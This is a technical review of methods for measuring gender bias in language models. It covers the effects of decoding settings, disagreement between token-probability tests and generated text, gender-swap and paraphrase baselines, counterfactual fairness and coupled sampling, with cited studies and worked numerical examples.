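Raising the temperature increased the share of GPT-2 texts with negative regard from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men. The gap shrank from 11 percentage points to less than 5, but only because the negative share rose faster for women, so a researcher who looked only at the gap would conclude that fairness had improved.

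Changing top-p sometimes also changed which group had the better scores. GPT-2's texts had less negative sentiment about Christians than about Muslims at low top-p values, but the order reversed at about 0.65. GPT-Neo's shares of negative regard were nearly equal across genders when top-p was 0.5, but not at other values.

Das and Balke (2022), in *Quantifying Bias from Decoding Techniques in Natural Language Generation*, tested six models, including a larger GPT-2, on prompts about Black and white people. Higher temperatures mostly went with less toxicity and less negative sentiment, whereas Dhamala and colleagues had found more negative texts at higher temperatures.

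Both teams used prompts from Sheng and colleagues and measured sentiment with VADER, but Das and Balke generated 50 tokens instead of a single sentence, used a larger version of GPT-2 and had a different cut-off for negative texts. Any of these differences could explain the conflict.

The choice of prompts may also matter more at low temperatures, because a model then writes nearly the same continuation every time. The 100 or 150 samples of a prompt can amount to one sentence repeated with small changes, and if that sentence is negative, almost all of the samples are negative. Using more prompts can fix this, unlike sampling more continuations of each one.

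### Reporting several settings

Akyürek and colleagues recommend reporting a table of results instead of a single score. Each row is a combination of prompts and decoding settings, and each column is a scoring tool. Their example uses GPT-3. These are the female-to-male ratios for 10 new tokens at a temperature of 1:

| Prompts | Regard | Toxicity, Detoxify | Toxicity, Perspective API | Sentiment, VADER | Sentiment, DistilBERT |
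|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 1.03 | 1.83 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| HONEST | 0.99 | 1.22 | 1.30 | 0.98 | 1.39 |

On the BOLD prompts, female texts are 83% more toxic according to Detoxify and 15% less toxic according to Perspective API. A paper that used only one of these tools would not reveal the disagreement. Dhamala and colleagues likewise ask researchers to try several decoding settings and report them, which many fairness studies had not done.

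A larger table makes it harder to miss a conflict between results or pick a convenient setting, but it doesn't show which result is right. Akyürek and colleagues suggest having people rate a sample of the texts, which could help decide between two toxicity tools, though the column for human ratings in their example is empty.

The table also needs estimates of sampling error, which their example lacks. The full version has 40 ratios. If a researcher tested each one at the usual 5% level, about two would appear to show bias in a model that had none.

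Results for 10-token continuations at a temperature of 1 are of little use to a company that generates long answers at a temperature of 0.6. The company would learn more from testing with prompts and settings close to its own, and with enough continuations to detect the smallest gap it would care about.

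## Do probabilities and generated text give the same answer?

Probabilities and generated text must agree in at least one case. With plain sampling, the share of continuations that start with "she" approaches the model's probability of "she" as the number of samples grows. Lum and colleagues conclude that the distinction between the two kinds of test often depends on how a test is implemented rather than on its content.

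This argument applies only to the first generated token, and only if the decoding rule doesn't change the model's probabilities. Studies of generated text usually score more than one token, and many use a decoding rule that does change them.

### What decoding does to a small gap

Suppose "he" has a probability of 0.55 after a prompt and "she" has 0.45, a ratio of 1.22. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to sum to 1, so the ratio becomes (0.55 / 0.45)^(1/T). At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio is 1.49.

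| Decoding rule | Texts with "he" | Texts with "she" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.05 |
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 55% | 45% | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next word, so it produces "he" every time whether "he" has a probability of 0.55 or 0.95. This makes a slight preference look as strong as a near-certain one. If a small change to the prompt moves "he" from 0.55 to 0.45 and makes "she" the most probable word, all the texts switch from "he" to "she".

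Top-k sampling can have a similar effect. If the three most likely tokens are "he" (0.30), "the" (0.25) and "she" (0.20), setting k = 2 removes "she", even though "he" was only 1.5 times as likely.

Plain sampling can also conflict with a probability test if the test reports only which pronoun is likelier. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, work out how often this happens when the pronoun is the next token:

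Least possible disagreement = 1 − p(likeliest pronoun) / Σ p(pronoun), summed over all the pronouns

If two pronouns have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, a single generated sample will use the less likely one 45% of the time. In Vig and colleagues' example, where "he" has a probability of 3.1% after "The nurse said that" and "she" 22.4%, the figure is 12% if only these two pronouns are considered. The two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because the probability comparison reports the more likely pronoun, while generation draws one at random from the same distribution. The disagreement disappears if the researcher compares the probability with the share of "she" over many samples.

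### What happens after the first token

"He" and "she" together account for 25.5% of the probability after "The nurse said that". About three-quarters of sampled continuations therefore begin with some other token, and if a pronoun comes at all, it comes later, in a context that the model has partly written itself. The probability that the first pronoun is "she" is a sum over all the openings h that the model might write before it, including no words at all:

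P(first pronoun is "she") = Σ p(h) × p(she | h)

A template test measures only the term in which h is empty, meaning that the pronoun comes immediately after the prompt. In an invented example, a model writes a pronoun immediately in 20% of texts and chooses "she" in 45% of those. In the other 80%, it first writes something like "after a long shift", then chooses "she" 70% of the time. The share of texts with "she" is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.65. The template test therefore shows a slight male lean, even though 65% of the texts use "she".

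Once a model has written "she", it will usually keep writing "she" for the same person, so ten female pronouns in one story are closer to one observation than to ten.

A longer text can also contain neither "he" nor "she". Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six leading models complete stories about seven talking animals of unspecified gender. The models often used "it" or no pronoun. According to GeekWire, singular "they" appeared only twice in thousands of stories, compared with roughly 3% of human-written responses. A test that rescales the probabilities of "he" and "she" to sum to 1 would not measure how often models use these alternatives.

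### Convergent validity

Two measures have convergent validity if they agree when they are meant to measure the same thing, called a construct. The construct might be the model's tendency to link nursing with women or to use the wrong pronoun for someone.

When two measures disagree, at least one is inaccurate or noisy, unless they measure different constructs, in which case both can be right. For example, a model may well give "she" a high probability after "The nurse said that" and still write bedtime stories with as many male nurses as female ones. So it matters how much a study kept the same between its two tests. The studies below are ordered from the closest comparison to the loosest.

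### The same items, scored both ways

Subramonian and colleagues studied misgendering, which here means using the wrong pronoun for someone whose pronouns the text has already given. This is a different problem from associating nurses with women, but it has the advantage that each answer is right or wrong. Of the three existing datasets they used, MISGENDERED and RUFF are probability tests with a blank to fill, and TANGO is a set of openings for a model to continue.

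They adapted each dataset to work with both methods. One MISGENDERED item introduces Reise, whose pronouns are "xe/xem/xyrs", and ends with "___ rarely showed any emotion". For the probability test, they filled the blank with "he", "she", "they" and "xe" and chose the version with the lowest perplexity. For the text test, they cut the item off before the blank, let the model write 50 tokens, and looked at the first pronoun. To convert TANGO from a text test to a probability test, they took the model's own continuation, kept it up to a point where it contained just one pronoun, and compared the perplexity of the text with each of the four pronouns in that place.

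The two methods conflicted on 20.2% of instances across six open models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral families, and on 24.2% of instances for "xe".

An agreement of almost 80% sounds fairly good, but it could arise by chance. If two unrelated tests each marked 89% of instances as correct, they would agree on about 80% of them. Subramonian and colleagues therefore also calculated a correlation for each model and pronoun, which is 0 for unrelated results and 1 for identical ones:

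| Dataset | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MISGENDERED | −0.05 | 0.18 |
| RUFF | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| TANGO | 0.40 | 0.76 |

On MISGENDERED and RUFF, the probability test barely predicted which items a model would get wrong when it wrote freely. Subramonian and colleagues suggest this may be because the models would rarely write sentences like those in the templates. Perplexity also depends on the words after the blank, such as "rarely showed any emotion", which a model that generates text from left to right hasn't written yet when it picks the pronoun.

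TANGO avoids this problem because the model itself writes the sentences. But the conversion also creates some agreement between the generated text and the probabilities, because a model that has written a sentence with "she" will often give the "she" version the lowest perplexity.

Sampling noise also lowers the correlations. Subramonian and colleagues sampled five texts for each item but used only one of them in this comparison, so a model that gets an item right 60% of the time is scored as either right or wrong on it. The correlations measure agreement on individual items, and two tests can disagree about which items a model gets wrong but still give it a similar overall error rate. That rate may be all someone needs to choose between models.

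Two of the researchers then read 2,400 of the texts generated from MISGENDERED and RUFF. They found errors in the automatic scoring, which looks only at the first pronoun. It misses a wrong pronoun later in the text, and it counts a "he" that correctly refers to another person as misgendering. It also counts a text without pronouns as correct, and OLMo-13B often just repeated the person's name or occupation. Some texts misgendered people without using a pronoun. For example, some models wrote that Elizabeth was a girl after a prompt that gave Elizabeth's pronouns as "he/him/his".

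Part of the disagreement between probabilities and generated text comes from errors in scoring the text. The human readers agreed with each other on 96% of a sample of 200 texts, but for many models the automatic scores agreed with the human scores less often than that.

### The same prompts under four framings

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, looked at how both methods react to the framing of a prompt. They tested six open instruction-trained models with physical attributes such as a moustache or long hair, and measured whether the models linked each attribute with "he", "she" or "they". They varied two things, which gives four framings:

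| | No mention of gender | Mention of gender |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear [attribute] is" | The same, with "gendered pronoun" in place of "word" |
| Instruction | A question asking what word comes to mind, then "The word is:" | A question asking what gendered pronoun comes to mind, then "The pronoun is:" |

To compare two framings, they took the absolute change in each pronoun's share, added the three changes together and halved the total:

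Shift = ½ × Σ | p₁(pronoun) − p₂(pronoun) |

If the shares of "he", "she" and "they" go from 60%, 20% and 20% to 30%, 20% and 50%, the shift is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3. A shift of 0 means the framing made no difference, and 1 means the two sets of pronouns don't overlap.

Most models had a very large average shift, about 0.5. Mentioning gender usually had more effect than adding an instruction, though Llama-3.1-8B was an exception. Across models, prompts that looked more like a bias test generally made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, but the results for "she" varied.

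These shifts are in the token probabilities, so a test that reads probabilities directly can still be affected by framing. Gao and Kreiss also checked whether "they" only delayed the choice of a gender, as in "They are a woman". Only 1.5% of the continuations with singular "they" went on to state a gender.

When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in the prompts of two published bias tests, the bias scores changed considerably and sometimes reversed. They suggest that models may have learned to respond differently to text that resembles a fairness test, but they don't claim that the models are aware of being tested. A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that the prompts ask for different things, since a request for "a gendered pronoun" is not a paraphrase of a request for "a word". Under either explanation, it is still a practical problem that the scores depend on how prominent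 gender is in the prompt.

Gao and Kreiss compared the methods on the same tasks and framings, replacing token probabilities with up to ten generated answers per prompt. Both methods showed similar patterns across tasks, but the shifts were larger for the generated choices. Gao and Kreiss describe this as an amplification of bias. The experiment shows that generated choices are more sensitive than probabilities to a prompt's wording, but they aren't necessarily more biased under any given wording.

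Given the decoding example, we would expect larger shifts in generated text. If a new framing moves "he" from 0.55 to 0.45 and "she" from 0.45 to 0.55, the probabilities shift by 0.1, but the answers under greedy decoding shift by 1, because they change from always "he" to always "she". Gao and Kreiss used each model's default decoding settings, so the effect in their data would be less extreme. Random variation also increases the measured shift. With only ten answers per framing, a model equally likely to choose "he" or "she" under both framings would still have an average shift of about 0.18.

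The comparison also had to exclude every combination of model, task and framing in which more than 60% of the answers contained no pronoun, which removed one of the four tasks completely. It therefore covers only combinations in which at least 40% of the answers contained a pronoun, whereas token probabilities are available for all of them.

### Stories and multiple-choice answers

A test that uses generated output can still be a poor guide to bias in longer text. Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, compared generated stories with answers to multiple-choice questions. They began with the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a widely used set of questions about short scenarios. In one scenario, a man and a woman have both dropped out of graduate school, and the question is which of them decided to pursue a different career. The ambiguous version doesn't settle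 this, so the correct answer is "unknown".

For the story version, Jin and colleagues added that "one" of the two plans to marry and adopt children, while "the other" has a new job opportunity. The model continues the story, and GPT-4 then reads the result and answers the BBQ question about it. They ran each story twice with the two people in the opposite order. They counted a pair of stories as neutral if neither story settled who was who, or if "one" was the first person mentioned both times (or the second person both times). Otherwise the pair counts for or against the stereotype:

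Bias = (share that fits the stereotype) − (share that goes against it)

A pair counts half if one story fits or contradicts the stereotype and the other does neither. Both of GPT-4o's stories fit the stereotype in 22.5% of English pairs, and only one did in 7.2%. Both contradicted it in 7.0% of pairs, and only one did in 6.0%. GPT-4o's score is therefore (22.5 + 3.6) − (7.0 + 3.0) = 16.1 percentage points, or 0.161.

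All ten models had a positive score in English, from 0.10 to 0.18, and 54% to 69% of their pairs were neutral. The multiple-choice results look completely different:

| Model | Bias in answers to ambiguous questions | Bias in stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Claude 3 Haiku is about 15 times as biased as GPT-4o in its answers, but the two are about equally biased in their stories. Across the ten models, Jin and colleagues found no relationship between the answer and story scores in English (a regression coefficient of 0.015, p = 0.83) and a slightly negative one in Korean (−0.102, p = 0.048).

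This compares two kinds of generated output, so it isn't evidence against token probabilities in particular. Gender is also only one of nine categories in the English version, and the overall scores may not hold for it. The results do show that a model can learn to answer "unknown" without changing what it writes in a story. The two tasks arguably measure different constructs. "Unknown" is an easy and correct answer to a question about missing information, but a story about two people usually has to specify which of them gets married and which takes the job.

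Scoring errors may also contribute to the gap. GPT-4 answered 97% of the original questions correctly, but the stories are longer, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may make more mistakes on them.

### Short prompts and realistic tasks

Lum and colleagues changed both the prompt and the outcome measure. In the 2025 version of their paper, all the short scores come from a single prompt, "[occupation] is", and the question about the physician and the secretary no longer appears. They used 20 occupations in which most workers are women and 20 in which most are men. They calculated neutrality, skew and stereotype from the probabilities of male and female next words.

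The realistic tasks were bedtime stories, user personas and English exercises, limited to 1,000, 150 and 100 tokens respectively. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per occupation and task. Lum and colleagues dropped texts without gendered pronouns and labeled each remaining text male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and female otherwise. They calculated the same three scores from the shares of male and female texts.

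They had token probabilities for seven models, three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. These are the rank correlations between the short test and each task, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order:

| Task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

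The average is 0.12. The short test ranks the 13B model as the least biased size of Llama 2 on all three scores. That model was the least biased in three of the nine realistic results, which is how many a random choice among the three sizes would get right on average. Across all seven models, the short test never identified the least biased one, while a random choice would have been right about one time in seven.

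With only seven models, however, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily miss a fairly strong relationship. The results give no support for using the short test in place of the realistic tasks, though it may still have some predictive value.

The three realistic tasks also hardly agreed with one another, even though they all use generated text and the same scoring, so the mismatch should not be attributed to the token probabilities. The average rank correlations were 0.04 for stories and personas, 0.06 for stories and exercises, and 0.18 for personas and exercises. Changing the task changed the order of the models even when the outcome measure stayed the same. The prompt "Nurse is" and a request for a bedtime story about a child who becomes a nurse probably measure different constructs, and a bedtime story and a user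 persona may as well.

Lum and colleagues checked several other explanations. For the Llama 2 models, they tried ten versions of the short prompt and ten of each realistic one. Scores varied more across versions of the short prompt than across versions of any realistic one, but averaging over the versions didn't produce a strong correlation. Comparing individual occupations instead of whole models didn't either. They also looked for groups of nearly identical texts, which would distort the shares, but the texts were varied enough.

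Sampling error may still have affected the neutrality scores. By itself, it produces an average absolute gap of about 0.15 with the 30 texts per occupation used for Llama 2 and 0.10 with the 64 used for Flan-PaLM. The Llama models would therefore look slightly more biased on this score even if there were no real difference.

Earlier studies had found weak links between measures of this kind. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 models, mostly variants of BERT and GPT-2. Its "intrinsic" measures included StereoSet and Kurita and colleagues' corrected probabilities. Lum and colleagues count this study among several that found such measures of little use for predicting bias in later applications. Another is *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues,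 2022), which compares bias measures for pretrained models. Subramonian and colleagues also cite that paper as evidence that template-based probability measures give inconsistent results. If two probability tests can disagree, a single one can't be expected to match generated text very closely.

### The case for each measure

Token probabilities have no sampling error for a given model and prompt. They also take little computation. The short test by Lum and colleagues needed 40 prompts per model, while their realistic tasks needed 3,600 texts for each Llama 2 model. A single English score in the study by Jin and colleagues required 464 stories and 928 readings by GPT-4.

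Comparing probabilities also requires no classifier, so it avoids both classifier bias and the kind of scoring errors that Subramonian and colleagues found by reading texts. Some applications use probabilities directly. A speech recognition program, for instance, may use a language model to choose between possible transcripts. For such a program, the relative probability of two sentences is what matters, and a test on generated stories would be irrelevant.

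The main argument for testing generated text is that readers see the text and not the probabilities. A parent who asks for a bedtime story never sees that "she" had a probability of 0.45. Generated text also reflects the decoding settings, the earlier text that the model wrote itself, and choices that a list of pronouns leaves out, such as repeating a name or calling someone a girl. Subramonian and colleagues therefore recommend matching the test to the application, using generated text for chatbots and probabilities for programs that rank sentences.

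Researchers can also combine the two methods by letting a model write from a realistic prompt, stopping it just before the first pronoun, and recording the probabilities of "he" and "she" at that point. In the example with "after a long shift", counting pronouns in 30 texts gives the 65% share of "she" with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Averaging the probabilities over the same 30 texts reduces the error to about 2 points. The gain is much smaller if the model has already written a name such as "Mary", because the probability of "she" is then close to 1. Researchers also need access to the token probabilities, which Lum and colleagues didn't have for GPT-4 or Mixtral.

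## Does swapping a gendered word isolate the effect of gender?

GPT-2's next-token probabilities depend only on the prompt, so if "nurse" becomes more likely when "He works as a" changes to "She works as a", the edit caused the increase. It is less clear that gender caused it, because the edit also changes other properties of the text. Researchers who use matched pairs usually attribute any difference in the output to gender, reasoning that the two prompts differ in nothing else.

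### What else changes with the word

One of these properties is word frequency. "He" is more common than "she" in most large text collections, and *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that some parameters in GPT-2's final prediction step are related to how common each word is.

The number of tokens can also change, especially when the swap involves names. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much more probable a string becomes if it is a single token. Many tokenisers rank strings and add them to the vocabulary until it reaches a fixed size. The study compared strings just above and just below this cut-off, which are similar except that only those above it are single tokens. Being a single token made a string up to 17 times as probable in small models, and about 2.7 times as probable in models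 with 850 million parameters. A test that compares the probabilities of two names could therefore be very misleading if only one of them is a single token. "He" and "she" are single tokens in GPT-2, so pronoun swaps avoid this problem.

Token counts also matter for names in the prompt. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) found that male names are more likely than female names to be a single token. "Nancy", for example, is two tokens in GPT-2. They put 686 names into questions about social situations and tried to predict each name's group from the wrong answers that misled a model. With BERT, they could usually tell male from female names even when the names had the same number of tokens. They could also tell short names from long ones within the same gender. The results for GPT-2 were similar but weaker, so token counts explain only part of the difference between names.

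A swap can also make a sentence sound odd. English speakers often write "CEO" for a man and "female CEO" for a woman, so "male CEO" is more unusual than "female CEO". Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with race in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*. They had language models classify the sentiment of sentences such as "A [race] cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics". Most of the models wrongly labelled sentences mentioning White people as negative more often than sentences mentioning other groups. The researchers suspect this happens because writers rarely state that someone is White, but they did not test that explanation directly. Pronouns are less affected because people write "he" about men as routinely as they write "she" about women.

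Sometimes the oddness is part of what a bias test should detect. "She is a plumber" is rarer than "He is a plumber" partly because few plumbers are women, and a model that has learned this has a gendered association. But "male CEO" is rare mostly because people tend to leave men's gender unstated, and a swap score can't distinguish between these two causes of rarity.

### Several versions of one treatment

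Medical researchers have a similar problem when a treatment comes in several versions. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give the example of an operation that any of three surgeons might perform. If a patient would recover with one surgeon but not with another, "the effect of surgery" on that patient has no single value. It has one only if every version leads to the same outcome, a condition they call treatment variation irrelevance:

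Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for all versions k and k′ of treatment a

Y(a, k) is the patient's outcome under version k of treatment a. The condition also matters in language research, and *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that assigning treatments at random doesn't guarantee that it holds.

Making a patient female in a text is a treatment with many versions, because a researcher can change the pronouns, the first name, "male" to "female", or "28M" to "28F". In an invented example, changing the pronouns makes a model 1 percentage point more likely to recommend a clinic visit, while changing the name makes it 6 points more likely. The average effect is 3.5 points if both versions are equally common, but 2 points if 80% of texts indicate gender by pronouns and the rest by name.

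VanderWeele and Hernan discuss two ways around this. Researchers can treat each version as a separate treatment and claim only to have measured, say, the effect of replacing "he" with "she". Or they can average over the versions, weighting each by how often people encounter it, which gives a patient who can't choose the surgeon the relevant estimate. For a chatbot, that would mean averaging over the ways its users actually reveal gender, and a single template is unlikely to give the same answer.

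### Counterfactual fairness

The phrase "counterfactual fairness" suggests a word swap, but its original definition is different. According to Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, a prediction about someone is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, including everything about the person that would then have been different. If A is the group, X the person's other observed features, U the unobserved background factors and Ŷ the prediction, the condition is

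P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The arrow means setting A to a value and working out what changes as a result. The researcher first infers U from what is known about the person, then changes A and recalculates everything that depends on it. This requires a causal model that specifies which variables depend on which.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A group member might have an aggression of 2 (these numbers are also invented). Group membership adds 1 to the driver's liking for red cars, making it 3. If the same driver were outside the group, that liking would be 2.

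| Insurer's risk formula | Actual driver | Only the group label changed | Group changed, with its consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for red cars | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Liking for red cars, minus 1 for group members | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The formula that uses only the preference for red cars overcharges the group, but its result doesn't change when only the label is swapped. The other formula predicts the right risk in both worlds, but its result does change when only the label is swapped. A test that swaps only the label would therefore wrongly pass the first formula and wrongly fail the second.

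Swapping the gendered words in a long biography changes "he" to "she" but leaves the career, hobbies and family life that gender may have influenced. A test of counterfactual fairness would also account for those influences. The two tests are nearly the same for a prompt like "The man worked as", which contains almost nothing else that gender could have affected. For longer texts, counterfactual fairness would require a causal model of how gender shapes a life and how people write about it, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying such a model requires strong assumptions.

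### The paraphrase baseline

Even an edit that has nothing to do with gender can change a model's output. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, therefore compared gender swaps with paraphrases. They used 919 medical diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the answer, and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate it):

| Model size | Answers changed by a gender swap | Answers changed by a paraphrase | p-value |
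|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

In the smaller model, the gender swap changed 14.9% of answers, but that was only about 7 more answers than the paraphrase changed. That difference could easily be chance, so the 14.9% is not strong evidence that the model is sensitive to gender. In the larger model, the swap changed about 13 more answers than the paraphrase did, a small but statistically significant difference.

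To make a fair comparison, Yang and colleagues match the size of the two edits:

1. Calculate the fraction of the prompt's tokens that the gender swap changes.
2. Ask another language model to reword the original prompt, keeping its meaning and changing about the same fraction of tokens.
3. Compare the change in output after the swap with the change after the rewording.

In one 58-token post about arm pain after sneezing, the gender swap changes one token, so the paraphrase also changes one, replacing "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense". Matching the size of the edits matters because larger edits have larger effects. Yang and colleagues found that rewording 5% of the tokens in a set of medical prompts changed 6% of the answers to one question, while rewording 60% changed 14%.

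They then re-analysed MedPerturb, a study which had concluded that changes in gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. The data consist of 100 patient descriptions with three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The four kinds of edit swapped gender, removed it, added uncertain language or added expressive language. Testing each edit on each question, with two Llama 3.1 models and five outcome measures, gave 120 tests against the paraphrase baseline. Only 5 were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for expressive language on the smaller model. None of the 60 gender tests was significant.

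The method can detect a strong effect. When Yang and colleagues asked the models "Is this patient male?", the gender swap changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. But with only 100 descriptions, the tests could miss a small effect. A paraphrase may also alter the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline and makes a gender effect harder to detect. The results therefore show that any gender effect was too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording in these data, not that there was none.

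### Full probabilities and direction

Counting changed answers misses shifts in probability that are too small to change the answer. Suppose a model's probability of "yes" is 0.95 for the original prompt, 0.85 after a gender swap and 0.93 after a paraphrase. The answer is "yes" each time, so neither edit counts as a change, although the swap lowered the probability five times as much as the paraphrase did.

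Yang and colleagues capture such shifts with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P / M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q / M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

The sums run over the possible answers. Dividing the result by ln 2 puts it on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). In the example, the JSD is 0.021 for the swap and 0.001 for the paraphrase, a difference of 0.020. The paired test checks whether the average difference across all prompts is greater than zero. Comparing the two edits on the same prompt removes much of the variation between prompts.

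In simulations with a known effect, the JSD detected moderate shifts almost every time, while measures based on changed answers often did little better than chance. The gap was widest when nearly all answers were the same. The smaller Llama model answered "yes" to one of the three MedPerturb questions in 99% of cases, so even a fairly large shift in probability would rarely produce a "no".

The JSD doesn't show the direction of a change, however. Suppose that swapping to female always raises the log-odds of "yes" (the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no") by 0.5, while a paraphrase raises them by 0.5 half the time and lowers them by 0.5 otherwise. The two edits cause changes of about the same size, so the paired test finds no difference between them, even though the average effect is 0.5 for the swap and zero for the paraphrase.

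Yang and colleagues use a regression to measure direction:

Δᵢ = β × dᵢ + εᵢ

Δᵢ is the log-odds after the gender swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase, and εᵢ is random variation. dᵢ is +1 if the swap makes the person female and −1 if it makes the person male. If a man's biography has a Δ of −0.5 and a woman's has +0.6, multiplying each by its d gives −0.5 and −0.6, and β is their average, −0.55. With equal numbers of men and women, a shift in log-odds that was the same for every text would cancel out of β.

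They applied this to 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, half of them about women, and asked two Qwen3 models which of the two jobs each person had. The estimate of β was −0.52 for the 8-billion-parameter model and −0.49 for the 32-billion one, with extremely small p-values. Making a person female therefore multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6, which would lower a probability of 50% to 38%.

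The rest of the biography usually made the job obvious, so the log-odds were rarely near zero. Their standard deviation was about 15 to 20, and a shift of 0.5 hardly ever changed the answer. Gender swaps changed the answer only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, this difference was no longer significant for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the JSD and regression results were significant.

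The lack of a direction test weakens another null result. In DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, describing a person as female instead of male raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 0.33 on average. None of the 14 demographic comparisons differed significantly from the paraphrase baseline, but those tests compared only the size of the changes, so they could have missed a modest, consistent preference.

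### A baseline for GPT-2 continuations

All of these tasks are classification or question answering, with a fixed set of answers. The baseline needs some changes for GPT-2 continuations, which have no such set.

Swapping "man" for "woman" in "The man worked as a" changes one of five tokens, so a matched paraphrase should also change one. Few single-token edits preserve the meaning of such a short prompt. For example, "The man works as a" changes the tense, which can matter a great deal, as it did when Seshadri and colleagues replaced "is" with "was". It would be better to use several rewordings, and longer prompts where possible.

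If the outcome measure is a probability, the rest is straightforward. The researcher compares how much the log-probability of "nurse" changes when "man" becomes "woman" and when the prompt about the man is reworded. For generated text, the researcher would need to score many continuations and compare three distances between sets of scores, such as the Wasserstein-1 distances that Huang and colleagues used for sentiment:

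| Comparison | What can cause a difference | Invented distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples from the same prompt about a man | Chance | 0.014 |
| Prompt about a man and its paraphrase | Chance and wording | 0.060 |
| Prompt about a man and its gender swap | Chance, wording and gender | 0.065 |

The swap adds almost nothing beyond the effect of the paraphrase. A researcher who checked only for chance would miss this and report a clear gender effect, since 0.065 is far above 0.014. The next step would be to repeat this comparison for many prompts and apply the paired test to the distances.

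FairPair compares a name swap only with repeated sampling, so it can't rule out an effect of wording. The MedPerturb data suggest this is a real weakness. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than sampling noise, but 12 of those were not significant against the paraphrase baseline. The two tests used different statistics, which may account for some of the gap.

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on a dataset about pain treatment. They measured the probability that the model's next token was "No", meaning the patient should not get pain medication. Of 28 comparisons between groups defined by race and gender, 5 were significant after correction. In one, "No" was 2.2 percentage points more likely for Asian men than for Asian women. But 18 of 28 paraphrase comparisons were also significant, including the one matched to that pair.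 These tests did take direction into account, so rewording alone can produce a consistent shift across 50 patients.

### Reusing the random draws

Generated text also varies by chance, and researchers can remove some of this variation by using the same random numbers for both prompts. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with a sampling rule called Gumbel-max. For each possible token t, the program draws a random number Uₜ from a fixed distribution, and then picks the token with the highest total:

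next token = the t with the largest ln p(t) + Uₜ

This gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The difference is that the program can reuse the draws after an edit. Suppose a model chooses only between "teacher" and "nurse", with these probabilities:

| | Teacher | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| After "The man worked as a" | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| After "The woman worked as a" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random draw U, used for both | 0.3 | 0.5 |

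For the man, "teacher" scores ln 0.6 + 0.3 = −0.21 and "nurse" scores ln 0.4 + 0.5 = −0.42, so the program writes "teacher". For the woman, "teacher" scores −0.39 and "nurse" scores −0.19, so it writes "nurse". With shared draws, the two texts get different jobs in 10% of cases, which equals the difference in probability. With separate draws, they get different jobs in 50% of cases, mostly by chance.

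The average difference between the prompts is the same either way, but its estimate is less noisy with shared draws. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, give the relationship for any two scores R and R′:

Variance with separate draws = variance with shared draws + 2 × Cov(R, R′)

Here Cov(R, R′) is the covariance of the two scores under shared draws, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. If the score is 1 for "nurse" and 0 for "teacher", the covariance is 0.2 and the variance falls from 0.49 to 0.09, so a researcher would need about 82% fewer samples for the same precision. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples in their experiments, which compared different models on the same prompt. The saving may be different for two prompts given to one model.

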